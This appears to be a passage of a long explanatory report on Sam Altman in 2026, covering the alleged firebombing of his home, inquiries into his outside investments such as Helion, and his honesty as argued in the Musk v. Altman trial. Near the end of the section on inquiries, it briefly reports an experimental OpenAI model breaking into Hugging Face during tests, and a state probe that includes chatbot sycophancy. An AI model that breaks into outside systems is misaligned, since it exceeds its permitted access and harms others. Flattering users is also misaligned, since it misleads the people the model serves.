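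These views were apparently not new. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, said Moreno-Gama had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". The group said he had no role in it.

The dates also count against the theory. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) cites records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle which indicate that Moreno-Gama checked into a hotel in the city on 6 April, the day the article went online. Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled from Texas to kill Altman. If the records and the allegation are both right, the article could have given him the idea only if he read it, decided on murder and reached San Francisco within a day. He could have read it during the four days before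 the attack, and it might have made him more determined, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Altman wrote his post within hours of the attack, before the complaint was public, so he could not have known any of this. OpenAI's Chris Lehane spoke the following week, after the alleged motive had been widely reported. He told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and blamed "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. The technology writer Om Malik accused Lehane of deflecting blame as political operatives do (Om.co, 2026).

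Lehane's theory fits the court papers better than the theory about the article, because the document is about extinction. But his argument is risky for OpenAI, because Altman had also warned of extinction and would share the blame if such warnings were responsible for what a disturbed reader does.

### Reports of a second attack

Many outlets reported two attacks on Altman's home that weekend. *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that two days after the firebombing, two people aged 25 and 23 allegedly shot at the house from a car, and that police later caught them. TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* also counted two attempted attacks. But Platformer reported that OpenAI had said a shooting near the property was unrelated.

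The accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. Nobody disputes that shots were fired close to the house, and Quiroz-Gutierrez himself says it is unclear whether the pair were targeting Altman. "Unrelated" could mean that the pair had no connection with Moreno-Gama, or that the shooting had nothing to do with Altman. OpenAI would have gained sympathy from a second attack on its chief executive, so its statement that there was no link is fairly credible. On this evidence, prosecutors say Altman was the target of one attack, and the motive for the nearby shooting is unknown.

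### The criminal case

Moreno-Gama faces state and federal charges. State prosecutors brought eight charges, including two counts of attempted murder. Newsday (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson in that case. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs under federal law.

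The prosecution and defense disagree mainly about the defendant's state of mind. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had been in an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best", as Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported. The bottle landed on a gate and hurt nobody, which helps her argument. The prosecution's best evidence against it is the document, whose author wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman and addressed him directly in case "by some miracle you live", according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said at the time that there was no evidence of mental illness and that she saw someone who understood his mission and "sought diligently to carry out that mission".

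According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the judge heard on 8 July that the accused man has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of going to trial. His lawyers said they were not seeking diversion for now. Ward said he had been in acute psychosis and was now being treated. If she is right, it is even harder to hold any article or campaign group responsible, since a psychotic person may take almost anything as a command.

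In June the police were trying to identify a young woman who had called the hotel to request a late checkout for Moreno-Gama, and were considering whether she had helped him. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. As of the July hearing, no court had decided whether Moreno-Gama did what prosecutors allege.

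### Casey Newton on "de-escalate the rhetoric"

Altman closed his post by welcoming "good-faith criticism and debate" and asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" in the meantime. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, condemned the attack and agreed with much of the post, but he found the call to de-escalate hollow. In 2015 Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 he compared building such systems to the Manhattan Project, and imagined the scientists asking themselves what they had done.

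Newton argued that the public had begun to believe what the heads of AI companies had been telling it for years. He thought people should be expected to "(non-violently) freak out" if the danger is as great as Altman once wrote, and he struggled to see what calmer rhetoric would consist of. He also thought people who can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence. Altman had praised democratic government in the post, but OpenAI was lobbying against several of the laws that might have given people that power.

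The campaigners offer the best answer to Newton's first point. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both warn of disaster from AI in terms as grave as anything Altman wrote in 2015, and both condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate. People can evidently say that a technology might kill everyone without encouraging violence against the people who build it. Altman was entitled to ask for that restraint, and he did not ask anyone to stop being afraid. In the same post, he called fear and anxiety about AI "justified".

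This defends the request in general, but not Altman's use of it against The New Yorker. Farrow and Marantz had printed his denials and rejected the worst rumours about him. If an article like that is incendiary, it is hard to see how a journalist could report serious accusations against the head of an AI company without being incendiary. Newton's point about lobbying was also sound when he made it in April, a month before OpenAI began to change its position on state laws.

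Hostility to AI had also led to violence elsewhere that was unrelated to the article. Days before the firebombing, someone fired thirteen shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "no data centers". Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Altman is "kind of the face of AI". He thought the firebomber was most likely a disturbed individual, but he also saw parallels with the unrest of the late nineteenth century, when technology changed faster than institutions could.

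### The board

OpenAI's directors could answer The New Yorker's question most directly by commissioning a new investigation and publishing the result. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, some board members told the reporters before the article came out that continuing doubts about the integrity of the WilmerHale review could create, in one director's words, "a need for another investigation".

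That remark came from an unnamed director and was about what might happen. Neither The Next Web's report on the fellowship nor TheWrap's report on Altman's post mentions a board statement or a new review. A private review would do little for the board's credibility, since the complaint about the last one was that outsiders couldn't read it. Even a short written account of who received the WilmerHale briefing, and when, would settle whether Altman was right about it.

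## Official inquiries into Altman's personal investments

The directors who fired Altman in 2023 were also worried about how little they knew about what he owned, though they did not explain this publicly. On 16 April 2026, ten days after The New Yorker's article went online, Berber Jin and Kate Clark of the Wall Street Journal published new reporting on the subject. Within a month, a congressional committee and a group of state attorneys general were asking about Altman's investments.

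According to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarizes the Journal's article, some of the directors who removed Altman felt they could not judge how he might profit from deals he made for OpenAI. The board that replaced them tightened its conflict rules and set up an audit committee, but OpenAI never published the details.

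### How Altman can gain without owning shares

Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, and the company paid him $66,000 in 2024. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator. Most of his known wealth is in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. If OpenAI invests in one of these companies or signs a large contract with it, his shares in that company may become more valuable.

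During the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May, his lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI and in which Altman held shares. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reported that the holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. The fusion company Helion Energy accounted for $1.7 billion of that.

Altman can benefit from a rise in the value of his shares without selling them. The Journal reported that he had pledged start-up shares as security for a JPMorgan line of credit and used the money to make more investments. Lenders usually lend more against shares that are worth more. Boards of public companies typically limit executives' outside investments and pay them largely in company shares, so that the executives lose money when the company does.

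### The Helion proposal

Helion is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, which no company has yet shown to be commercially viable. Altman invested $375 million in its 2021 funding round, three quarters of the total, and chaired its board for more than a decade. GeekWire reported that he testified to owning roughly a third of the company.

The Journal reported that Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, as part of a round expected to reach $1 billion. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its $5.4 billion valuation in January 2025. OpenAI would have received only about 1.4 per cent of the company. Because the price of new shares sets the paper value of existing ones, Altman's holding would have risen from about $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion. He might have been able to borrow against his shares, though not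 necessarily to sell them at that price.

OpenAI had a business reason to deal with Helion, because it needs enormous amounts of electricity. Altman testified that "a huge percentage" of his time goes on securing energy and computing power. Microsoft had already agreed to buy electricity from Helion's first plant, starting in 2028. The price is harder to justify. The Journal reported that Helion was behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough and was running low on cash, and OpenAI staff who reviewed the proposal doubted that the technology would work. Some of them stayed out of an internal Slack channel about the deal because they feared their messages would end up in court, but employees of a company that is already being sued have reason to be careful about what they write.

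OpenAI decided not to invest in Helion, but it separately agreed to a deal giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from the company by 2035, about as much as fifty large nuclear reactors produce. Helion then cited the contract in talks with potential investors. The deal could therefore raise the value of Altman's Helion shares even though OpenAI bought no shares itself and, according to Altman's testimony, has never bought or received any electricity from Helion. An option on power that might never exist could still be worth having for OpenAI if it costs little, but the price and terms are not public.

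In May, Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* described the Helion deal as "still ongoing". That is true of the power agreement but not of the investment, if the Journal is right.

Without OpenAI, Helion planned a smaller round of $250 million, but Helion (2026) announced on 4 June that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion. At that valuation, Altman's stake would be worth about $4.6 billion, assuming he had not bought or sold shares since late 2025. Thrive Capital, the firm of Altman's friend Josh Kushner, led the round, and SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 took part, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fusion power startup Helion valued at $15.5B in $465M funding round* (2026).

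Both firms also invest in OpenAI. The Journal reported that Altman had earlier asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalizing a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. It also reported that SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal himself. OpenAI's conflict rules would be hard to apply to such a request because no OpenAI money goes to Helion. Anyone negotiating an investment in OpenAI would have a reason to keep Altman happy, though SoftBank may have backed Helion because it liked the company.

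### Stoke Space and Reddit

Altman also approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker, in the summer of 2025 and suggested that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. The plan included data centers in orbit. Goel's *Did Altman eye a SpaceX rival?* had already covered the approach and noted that the talks stalled, but the Journal first reported that Altman's husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, the couple's family office. In February 2026 Altman publicly called data centers in space "ridiculous", which surprised some people involved in the negotiations.

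The Reddit deal is more awkward for Altman because it went ahead. He helped negotiate a $200 million agreement for OpenAI to use Reddit's data while he owned a significant stake in Reddit. Altman testified that the deal came out of mediation, under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. If so, the directors knew about the conflict and accepted it. They may have had good reasons, but recusal (stepping aside from a decision because of a personal interest) is meant to keep executives out of this kind of negotiation.

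Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman helped found, is a weaker example. OpenAI backed it in January, and Altman sits on its board, but Business Today reports that he holds no equity in it.

### Altman's recusals and Taylor's testimony

Altman's main defence is that he took no part in OpenAI's decisions about Helion. When Molo asked him what his recusal had meant in practice, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He said he knew of a second agreement with Helion in March 2026 but was not familiar with its details. He left Helion's board that month, saying that holding both roles had become untenable as the companies explored working together (Lamba, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*). He kept his shares and promised to stay out of the negotiations.

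OpenAI's refusal to invest is the best evidence that these safeguards work, because its chief executive wanted the deal and would have gained billions on paper.

Altman's recusal, as he described it, began only after he had proposed the Helion deal. Employees assessing the investment knew that it was their chief executive's idea and that he owned much of Helion. A stricter rule would have barred him from suggesting it and left others to look for energy suppliers, though they would have had to search without his knowledge of fusion companies, which is probably greater than that of most people at OpenAI. Altman also left Helion's board late, since he was chairing it and leading OpenAI when the two companies made their first power agreement in 2024.

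Other senior people had conflicts too. Brockman disclosed during the trial that he owned stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund. California Insider reported that Altman and Brockman both have stakes in Helion, and that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that she had been uneasy about a Helion deal. Zilis is close to Musk, so her criticism was convenient for his case. Brockman's holdings are a matter of fact, however, and they mean that he, as OpenAI's president, would also have needed to stand aside.

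Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified on 11 May that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his links to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. Taylor joined the board only after Altman's firing, so his testimony does not contradict the earlier directors' complaint. Altman may have become more open once the new board asked more questions. Taylor should know what Altman has disclosed since then, but he also has an interest in saying that his board's supervision works. OpenAI could support his account by publishing its conflict-of-interest policy.

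### The House Oversight Committee's letter

On 8 May, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman. The committee said it was investigating whether executives use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of other companies in which they hold an interest (House Oversight Committee, 2026). The letter gives the Journal's figures for Helion: Altman's $375 million, the proposed $500 million from OpenAI and the valuation of about $35 billion.

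In his letter, Comer asked for a briefing by 22 May from the OpenAI officer who oversees the audit committee's work on conflicts of interest. He also requested, by the same date, all documents about that committee since 2015 and every past and present conflict-of-interest policy for directors and officers. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that Comer had demanded testimony from Altman, but the letter contains no such demand. The letter is a request, not a subpoena, so it does not legally compel OpenAI to answer.

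The letter's concern about charitable money only partly fits the Helion proposal. Musk, the largest early donor, gave about $38 million, so donations on that scale could not have paid for a $500 million investment. But the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns about 26 per cent of the business, so if OpenAI had made the investment and lost all of it, the foundation's share of the loss would have been about $130 million.

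Comer also simplified the events of 2023. He wrote that, according to news reports, the directors had asked Altman to step down because they knew so little about his investments. In Business Today's account of the Journal's article, this worried the directors but was not their whole reason. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review says the board did not act over concerns about the company's finances, though this may not cover Altman's personal finances.

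### The attorneys general's letter

Four days after Comer's letter, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, wrote to Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", meaning that he had used his position at OpenAI to benefit himself. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists the states as Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia. The first reports counted only six.

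Columbia Gorge News sets out what the attorneys general want OpenAI to disclose before it sells shares to the public. They ask for a full account of Altman's investments in companies that deal with OpenAI or might, and of how OpenAI will manage his conflicts after the sale. They want the board's specific 2023 findings about his candor. They also want a list of every deal he proposed that would have helped a company he had invested in, with an explanation of how the board approved or rejected it.

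The request for rejected deals goes furthest beyond existing disclosure rules. Federal rules already require a company that is going public to disclose recent or currently proposed transactions in which an executive has a significant interest, but a proposal that OpenAI had turned down, such as the investment in Helion, might never be disclosed. Disclosing rejected proposals would let investors see how often Altman asks OpenAI to help companies he owns and how often its directors refuse.

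According to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026), the attorneys general argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI. Many pension funds hold index funds, which buy shares of every company in a stock index, and a company as large as OpenAI would probably join the main indexes. This is a good reason for states to care about Altman's conflicts of interest, but a poor argument for relying on disclosure, because index funds would have to buy the shares whatever OpenAI disclosed. Disclosure could still help by lowering the share price to reflect the risk, or by discouraging Altman from proposing deals that involve those conflicts.

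The attorneys general also treated Altman's lack of OpenAI shares as a problem, writing that his finances have "only limited alignment" with the company's. One per cent of OpenAI would be worth about $8.5 billion at its $852 billion valuation, roughly what Altman stood to gain on paper from Helion at a $35 billion valuation. Someone who owned both stakes would have to weigh a bad deal's cost to OpenAI against its benefit to Helion, but Altman would bear very little of that cost. Giving him shares would fix this, but also give him a personal reason to put OpenAI's profits ahead of its charitable mission.

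### What prompted the inquiries

The House letter does not cite The New Yorker. Its footnotes cite only the Journal, Reuters, Forbes and the House's own rules. Its account of Helion comes from the Journal, and its account of Brockman's disclosures in court that week comes from Reuters.

The attorneys general's requests also closely follow the Journal's reporting. The passages of their letter quoted by their offices and news outlets don't mention The New Yorker, though it could appear elsewhere in the text. The Journal had examined the subject long before April. Its 2024 investigation, covered by Quartz, valued Altman's holdings at $2.8 billion or more and raised the same question about conflicts. The New Yorker's article may have made politicians more willing to believe the worst of Altman, but the available evidence points to the Journal's reporting and the trial as the causes of both letters.

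### Whether the inquiries are partisan

Raw Story's *GOP zeroes in on Sam Altman for self-dealing* accused Republicans of investigating conflicts of interest selectively. The left-leaning site said they had refused to look into a $500 million investment by United Arab Emirates officials in the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, and had not investigated possible self-dealing when Qatar gave President Trump a $400 million aircraft.

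The comparison is a fair criticism of Comer, whose committee could investigate both. It applies less to the attorneys general, because their letter was about a share sale that could affect their states' pension funds. But funds in Democratic states would have to buy the same shares, and no Democratic attorney general signed. Still, Altman is an odd target for a purely partisan campaign, since he gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund and, according to the Journal, has supported Republican efforts to write AI rules that suit the industry.

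Questions about conflicts of interest at OpenAI have also come from outside the Republican Party. *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* (Russell) reported that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of groups skeptical of AI, had asked California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, to examine a contract with the chip company Cerebras. In July an opinion article in Fortune (2026) urged the SEC to make sure investors understood OpenAI's conflicts of interest. Altman owned about a third of a company that OpenAI had agreed it might buy power from, which raises a question about conflicts even if Comer's motives were entirely political.

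### The inquiries since May

KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge in Musk's case dismissed his claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The dismissal did not end the House inquiry or settle the issues the attorneys general had raised. As of December 2026, it is unclear what OpenAI gave Comer's committee. He had asked for a briefing and documents rather than a public hearing, so the company could have complied fully without outsiders knowing.

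It is also unclear whether the SEC acted on the attorneys general's letter. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported on 8 June that OpenAI had filed preliminary papers for a share sale. The SEC reviews such drafts privately, so any questions it asked about Helion would not have been made public during the review.

A much larger state investigation began that month, but it appears to have little to do with Altman's money. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* reported that 42 attorneys general, led by Letitia James of New York, had subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June. The reported subjects include advertising, the handling of health data, the treatment of minors and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users), but not Altman's investments. Fortune (2026) described the investigation as about the safety of ChatGPT's users.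 OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

By August, eight of the ten states that had written to the SEC had also joined a separate demand, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), that OpenAI stop the tests in which one of its experimental models had broken into Hugging Face unless it could show that it could run them safely. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena about the break-in.

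## Altman's honesty on trial in Musk v. Altman

Three weeks after The New Yorker published its article, a federal court in Oakland, California, began hearing Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI. Several of Altman's former colleagues who appear in the article testified about him under oath. The lawsuit predated the article. Musk first sued in February 2024 and filed a new suit in federal court that August. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss his main claim and ordered a jury trial for late April, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported.

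### Musk's claims

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. He had given OpenAI about $38 million, and he argued that its founders took the money on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit working for the good of humanity. He said this gave them a legal duty to use the money for that purpose, and that they broke it by building a profit-making company. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning they had kept gains they had no right to, and accused Microsoft of helping them. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had put no restrictions on his donations and had himself joined discussions about a for-profit subsidiary, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

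News organizations reported that Musk wanted either $134 billion or about $150 billion, all of it for charity. He also asked the court to undo OpenAI's conversion, take Altman off the nonprofit's board and remove both men as officers of the company, according to NPR's report on the opening day (WYSU, 2026). These revised demands were first reported on 7 April, a day after the article. But Musk's lawyers were preparing for a trial date that the judge had set in January, so the timing is weak evidence of a connection. In its reply to the court, OpenAI (2026) pointed out that the judge had already refused once to block its restructuring.

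Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into two phases, one on liability and a second, if necessary, on remedies. Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) explains that the nine jurors would only advise her on liability, and she would make the decision.

Musk dropped his fraud claims two days before jury selection, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. To prove fraud, he would have had to show that someone deceived him, but a court could decide the remaining claims without finding that Altman had lied.

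Both sides nevertheless spent much of the trial on character. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no smoking-gun document or contract. The judge said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". In his closing argument, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, said of Altman, "If you don't believe him, they cannot win."

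### Molo's cross-examination

Altman told the jury on 12 May that in 2017 Musk had insisted on complete control of a proposed for-profit company. Musk said he wanted control only at first but would not sign a contract saying so, Bloomberg reported. Altman also said that none of the founders had promised Musk that they would never set up a for-profit subsidiary, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

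Molo began by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said he believed so. When Molo asked whether he didn't know, Altman replied, "I'll just amend my answer to yes," as Futurism reported. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* gives the fullest account of what followed. Asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said, "I'm sure there is some time in my life where I have not." He denied telling lies to advance his business interests. He said he did not think he had misled people he did business with, but couldn't say whether they thought he had. He settled on "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," which most reports quoted.

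Several of the answers that WIRED recorded are direct enough, although The Mendocino Voice thought Altman had avoided giving direct answers. His admission that he has sometimes told an untruth does not count against him, because anyone who denied ever doing so would be lying. His answer about business partners is more interesting, because he had not denied the pattern when Farrow and Marantz asked him about it. In court he came much closer to denying it, although by saying "I do not think so" he allowed that he may have forgotten.

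Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported that Molo then asked about the New Yorker article that "basically calls you dishonest". OpenAI's lawyers objected, and the judge wanted him to move on. Tech Brew also reported that she quickly shut the question down. The jurors therefore learned little more than that the article existed and how Molo summarized it. This was fair to Altman, because courts are wary of secondhand statements when the other side cannot question whoever made them, and much of the article consists of such statements, some from unnamed people.

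Molo had better material in the testimony of earlier witnesses. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, he cited eight people who had said that Altman misled or lied to others. One was Musk, who was suing Altman and owned a competing company, so his opinion adds very little. DW reported that Molo also quoted a former director's phrase, "toxic culture of lying". Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all said under oath that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them, according to The Mendocino Voice. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it, which is a weak answer because he was rejecting testimony he said he didn't know.

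One of Molo's examples was Altman's 2023 testimony to a Senate committee. Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI and did not mention his indirect interest through Y Combinator. He held no shares directly, but the senators presumably wanted to know whether he could profit from the company, and through Y Combinator he could. How much this matters depends partly on the size of the interest. Still, the omission is on the record, whereas most accusations against Altman depend on someone's memory of a private conversation.

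Molo was less convincing when he accused Altman of lying earlier that day about Musk's wish to make OpenAI part of Tesla. Lopatto reported that Altman had been unsure about this in a pretrial deposition. Altman asked to see the context, and Molo refused. Witnesses often become more certain of events after rereading old emails, so the change is poor evidence of a lie.

### How the testimony compares with the article

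Murati's evidence is especially useful because she criticized Altman without wanting him gone. In September 2022, more than a year before the firing, she wrote a memo titled "Feedback from Mira to Sam (only Sam had access to this)", which came to light at the trial. She complained that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals caused "chaos and churn", and that the company talked about focus while trying to do everything at once. The memo adds to the article's picture of how Altman ran OpenAI, but it describes bad management, not lying. It does weaken the suspicion that his colleagues invented their complaints only after deciding to remove him.

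The jurors also watched a video of Murati's deposition. When a lawyer asked whether, by autumn 2023, she had thought Altman was honest, she paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." She said he had undermined her work and set executives against one another. Her testimony supports the article's general claim, though her words were milder than Sutskever's or Amodei's. Bloomberg reported that she accused Musk of "creating chaos" among senior executives, while AI Law Wiki says she accused Altman. Altman is the likelier target, since she had used the word "chaos" about his leadership in 2022.

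Sutskever confirmed the most important part of the article's account of him. According to The Standard, he testified that he had collected examples of Altman's failings for more than a year. He had therefore begun long before he sent his memos to the other directors, and the firing that looked sudden to outsiders was not sudden to him. If he wrote the examples down as they happened, they are more reliable than memories. But someone who spends a year looking for a colleague's failings will usually find some, which makes it a little more likely that the memos were selective.

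Sutskever seems to have had doubts about Altman before the quarrels of 2023. Molo showed the court a message that Sutskever and Brockman had sent Altman during the 2017 negotiations over OpenAI's structure. They wrote that they did not trust his judgments during the process and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked about his political goals, and Altman told the jury that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. Sutskever and Brockman questioned Altman's motives in the message but did not accuse him of lying. Their doubts may be why Altman promised them, when he became chief executive, that he would resign if both thought it necessary. Brockman sided with Altman in 2023 despite his earlier doubts.

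Toner and McCauley had told much of their story before. Bloomberg reported that former directors testified that they removed Altman for a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". The testimony confirms the article's explanation that they acted on a pattern rather than one large offence. The reference to oversight also widens the complaint, since a chief executive can resist oversight by withholding information without saying anything false. Bloomberg and The Mendocino Voice report the directors' conclusion but not the incidents behind it, so the testimony supports the article's general charge better than its specific stories about safety reviews.

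Altman refused to concede the directors' claim that they had fired him for lying to them, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review also cited a breakdown in trust. But the directors could have lost trust in him because he lied to them, so his explanation does not rule theirs out.

The four witnesses are not independent of one another, because Sutskever, Toner and McCauley voted together to remove Altman, and Murati agreed to take his place. All four already appear in the article or in earlier reporting about the firing, so the trial produced few new critics. But it put the existing ones under oath, where lying is a crime, and let OpenAI's lawyers challenge them. Amodei's notes are the best sign that Sutskever did not reach his view of Altman alone, but Amodei was not among the four.

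### Evidence in Altman's favour

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that he felt Altman had "been honest" with him in all their direct dealings. Achiam worked for Altman's company, but he too was under oath. His experience does not refute Murati's, because an executive can be honest with one colleague and mislead another. It is evidence against the former director's phrase "toxic culture of lying", if that meant dishonesty was everywhere at OpenAI.

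OpenAI's lawyers also reminded the jury that the vast majority of employees had signed the 2023 letter supporting Altman's return. The letter is strong evidence that staff wanted him to run the company, but only weak evidence that they found him truthful. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and both later testified against him. Murati said OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" during the crisis, and that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive despite her concerns. Other employees may have reasoned the same way.

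As the trial began, Paul Graham defended Altman on X, writing that he was much like other powerful people in Silicon Valley and adding, "I don't think he's less honest than Elon." The Ringer (2026) quoted this alongside the New Yorker article in its account of Altman's testimony. Gruber had complained that Graham's earlier statement never called Altman honest. This one doesn't quite do so either, since it only compares his honesty with Musk's.

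OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that Musk's team had resorted to "character assassination" because it could not prove its case. After the cross-examination, Altman's lawyers filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". They had a point about some of his questions. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) noted that Musk's side also used older criticism from Altman's career as an executive and investor, which had little to do with whether OpenAI had accepted a charitable trust. But the sworn evidence of four former colleagues was not "unsubstantiated". Altman's honesty was also legally relevant, because he was asking the jury to believe he had made no promise to Musk and had kept him informed.

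### The verdict

On 18 May, after 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, the jurors took less than two hours to reach a unanimous verdict for OpenAI. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that they did not get past the first question on the verdict form, whether Musk had sued in time.

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for bringing a legal claim. Musk filed his federal case on 5 August 2024. Swift and Miller (2026) reported in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* that the jury found he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, more than three years earlier. KTVU reported that OpenAI's lawyer had argued in closing that any charitable trust ended in September 2020, when Musk stopped contributing. The claim against Microsoft failed too, because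 it depended on the claim against OpenAI.

Gonzalez Rogers was free to disagree with the jury, but she adopted its verdict immediately and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict ended the hearings on damages, which had already begun.

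Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable purpose or whether Altman is honest. Jurors heard that Brockman had written in his journal about how he might make a billion dollars, but they never had to decide what that meant for the charity. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Savitt was happy with the verdict even though it left open whether his clients had stayed true to the mission. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, on the University of Western Australia's website, concluded more broadly that private individuals are an unreliable means of making nonprofits keep their promises.

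The verdict gives some support to Altman's testimony that he kept Musk informed of OpenAI's plans until Musk started a competing company. The jury found that Musk knew enough to sue by August 2021. If that is right, Altman cannot have completely hidden the move towards profit from him. But the jurors could have worked out what Musk knew from old messages and Musk's own evidence, without trusting Altman, so Molo was wrong that OpenAI could not win unless they believed Altman.

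### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). He argued that the ruling would set a precedent for looting charities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That accusation is hard to reconcile with her January decision to let his case go to trial over OpenAI's objections.

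The judge indicated that Musk would have trouble on appeal because the date by which he knew about OpenAI's conduct is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings supported by good evidence. Musk may also have to wait, because a losing party usually cannot appeal until the trial court has dealt with every claim, and this trial covered only three of the dozens he had made. Molo said he would ask permission to appeal sooner.

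Musk's other claims include the argument that OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law when they raised money (SFist, 2026). The trial did not help this argument. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) quotes the judge's remark that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". In July she issued an order that could let the antitrust claims go ahead, but Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, doubted they would succeed.

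OpenAI has countersued Musk, accusing him of harassing the company and of making a sham $97.4 billion offer for it in February 2025 to disrupt its fundraising. Daily Journal reported in *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) that the judge had allowed those claims to proceed. If they reach a jury, Musk will have to defend his own sincerity. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that the Ninth Circuit has ruled on the May verdict.

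## OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public

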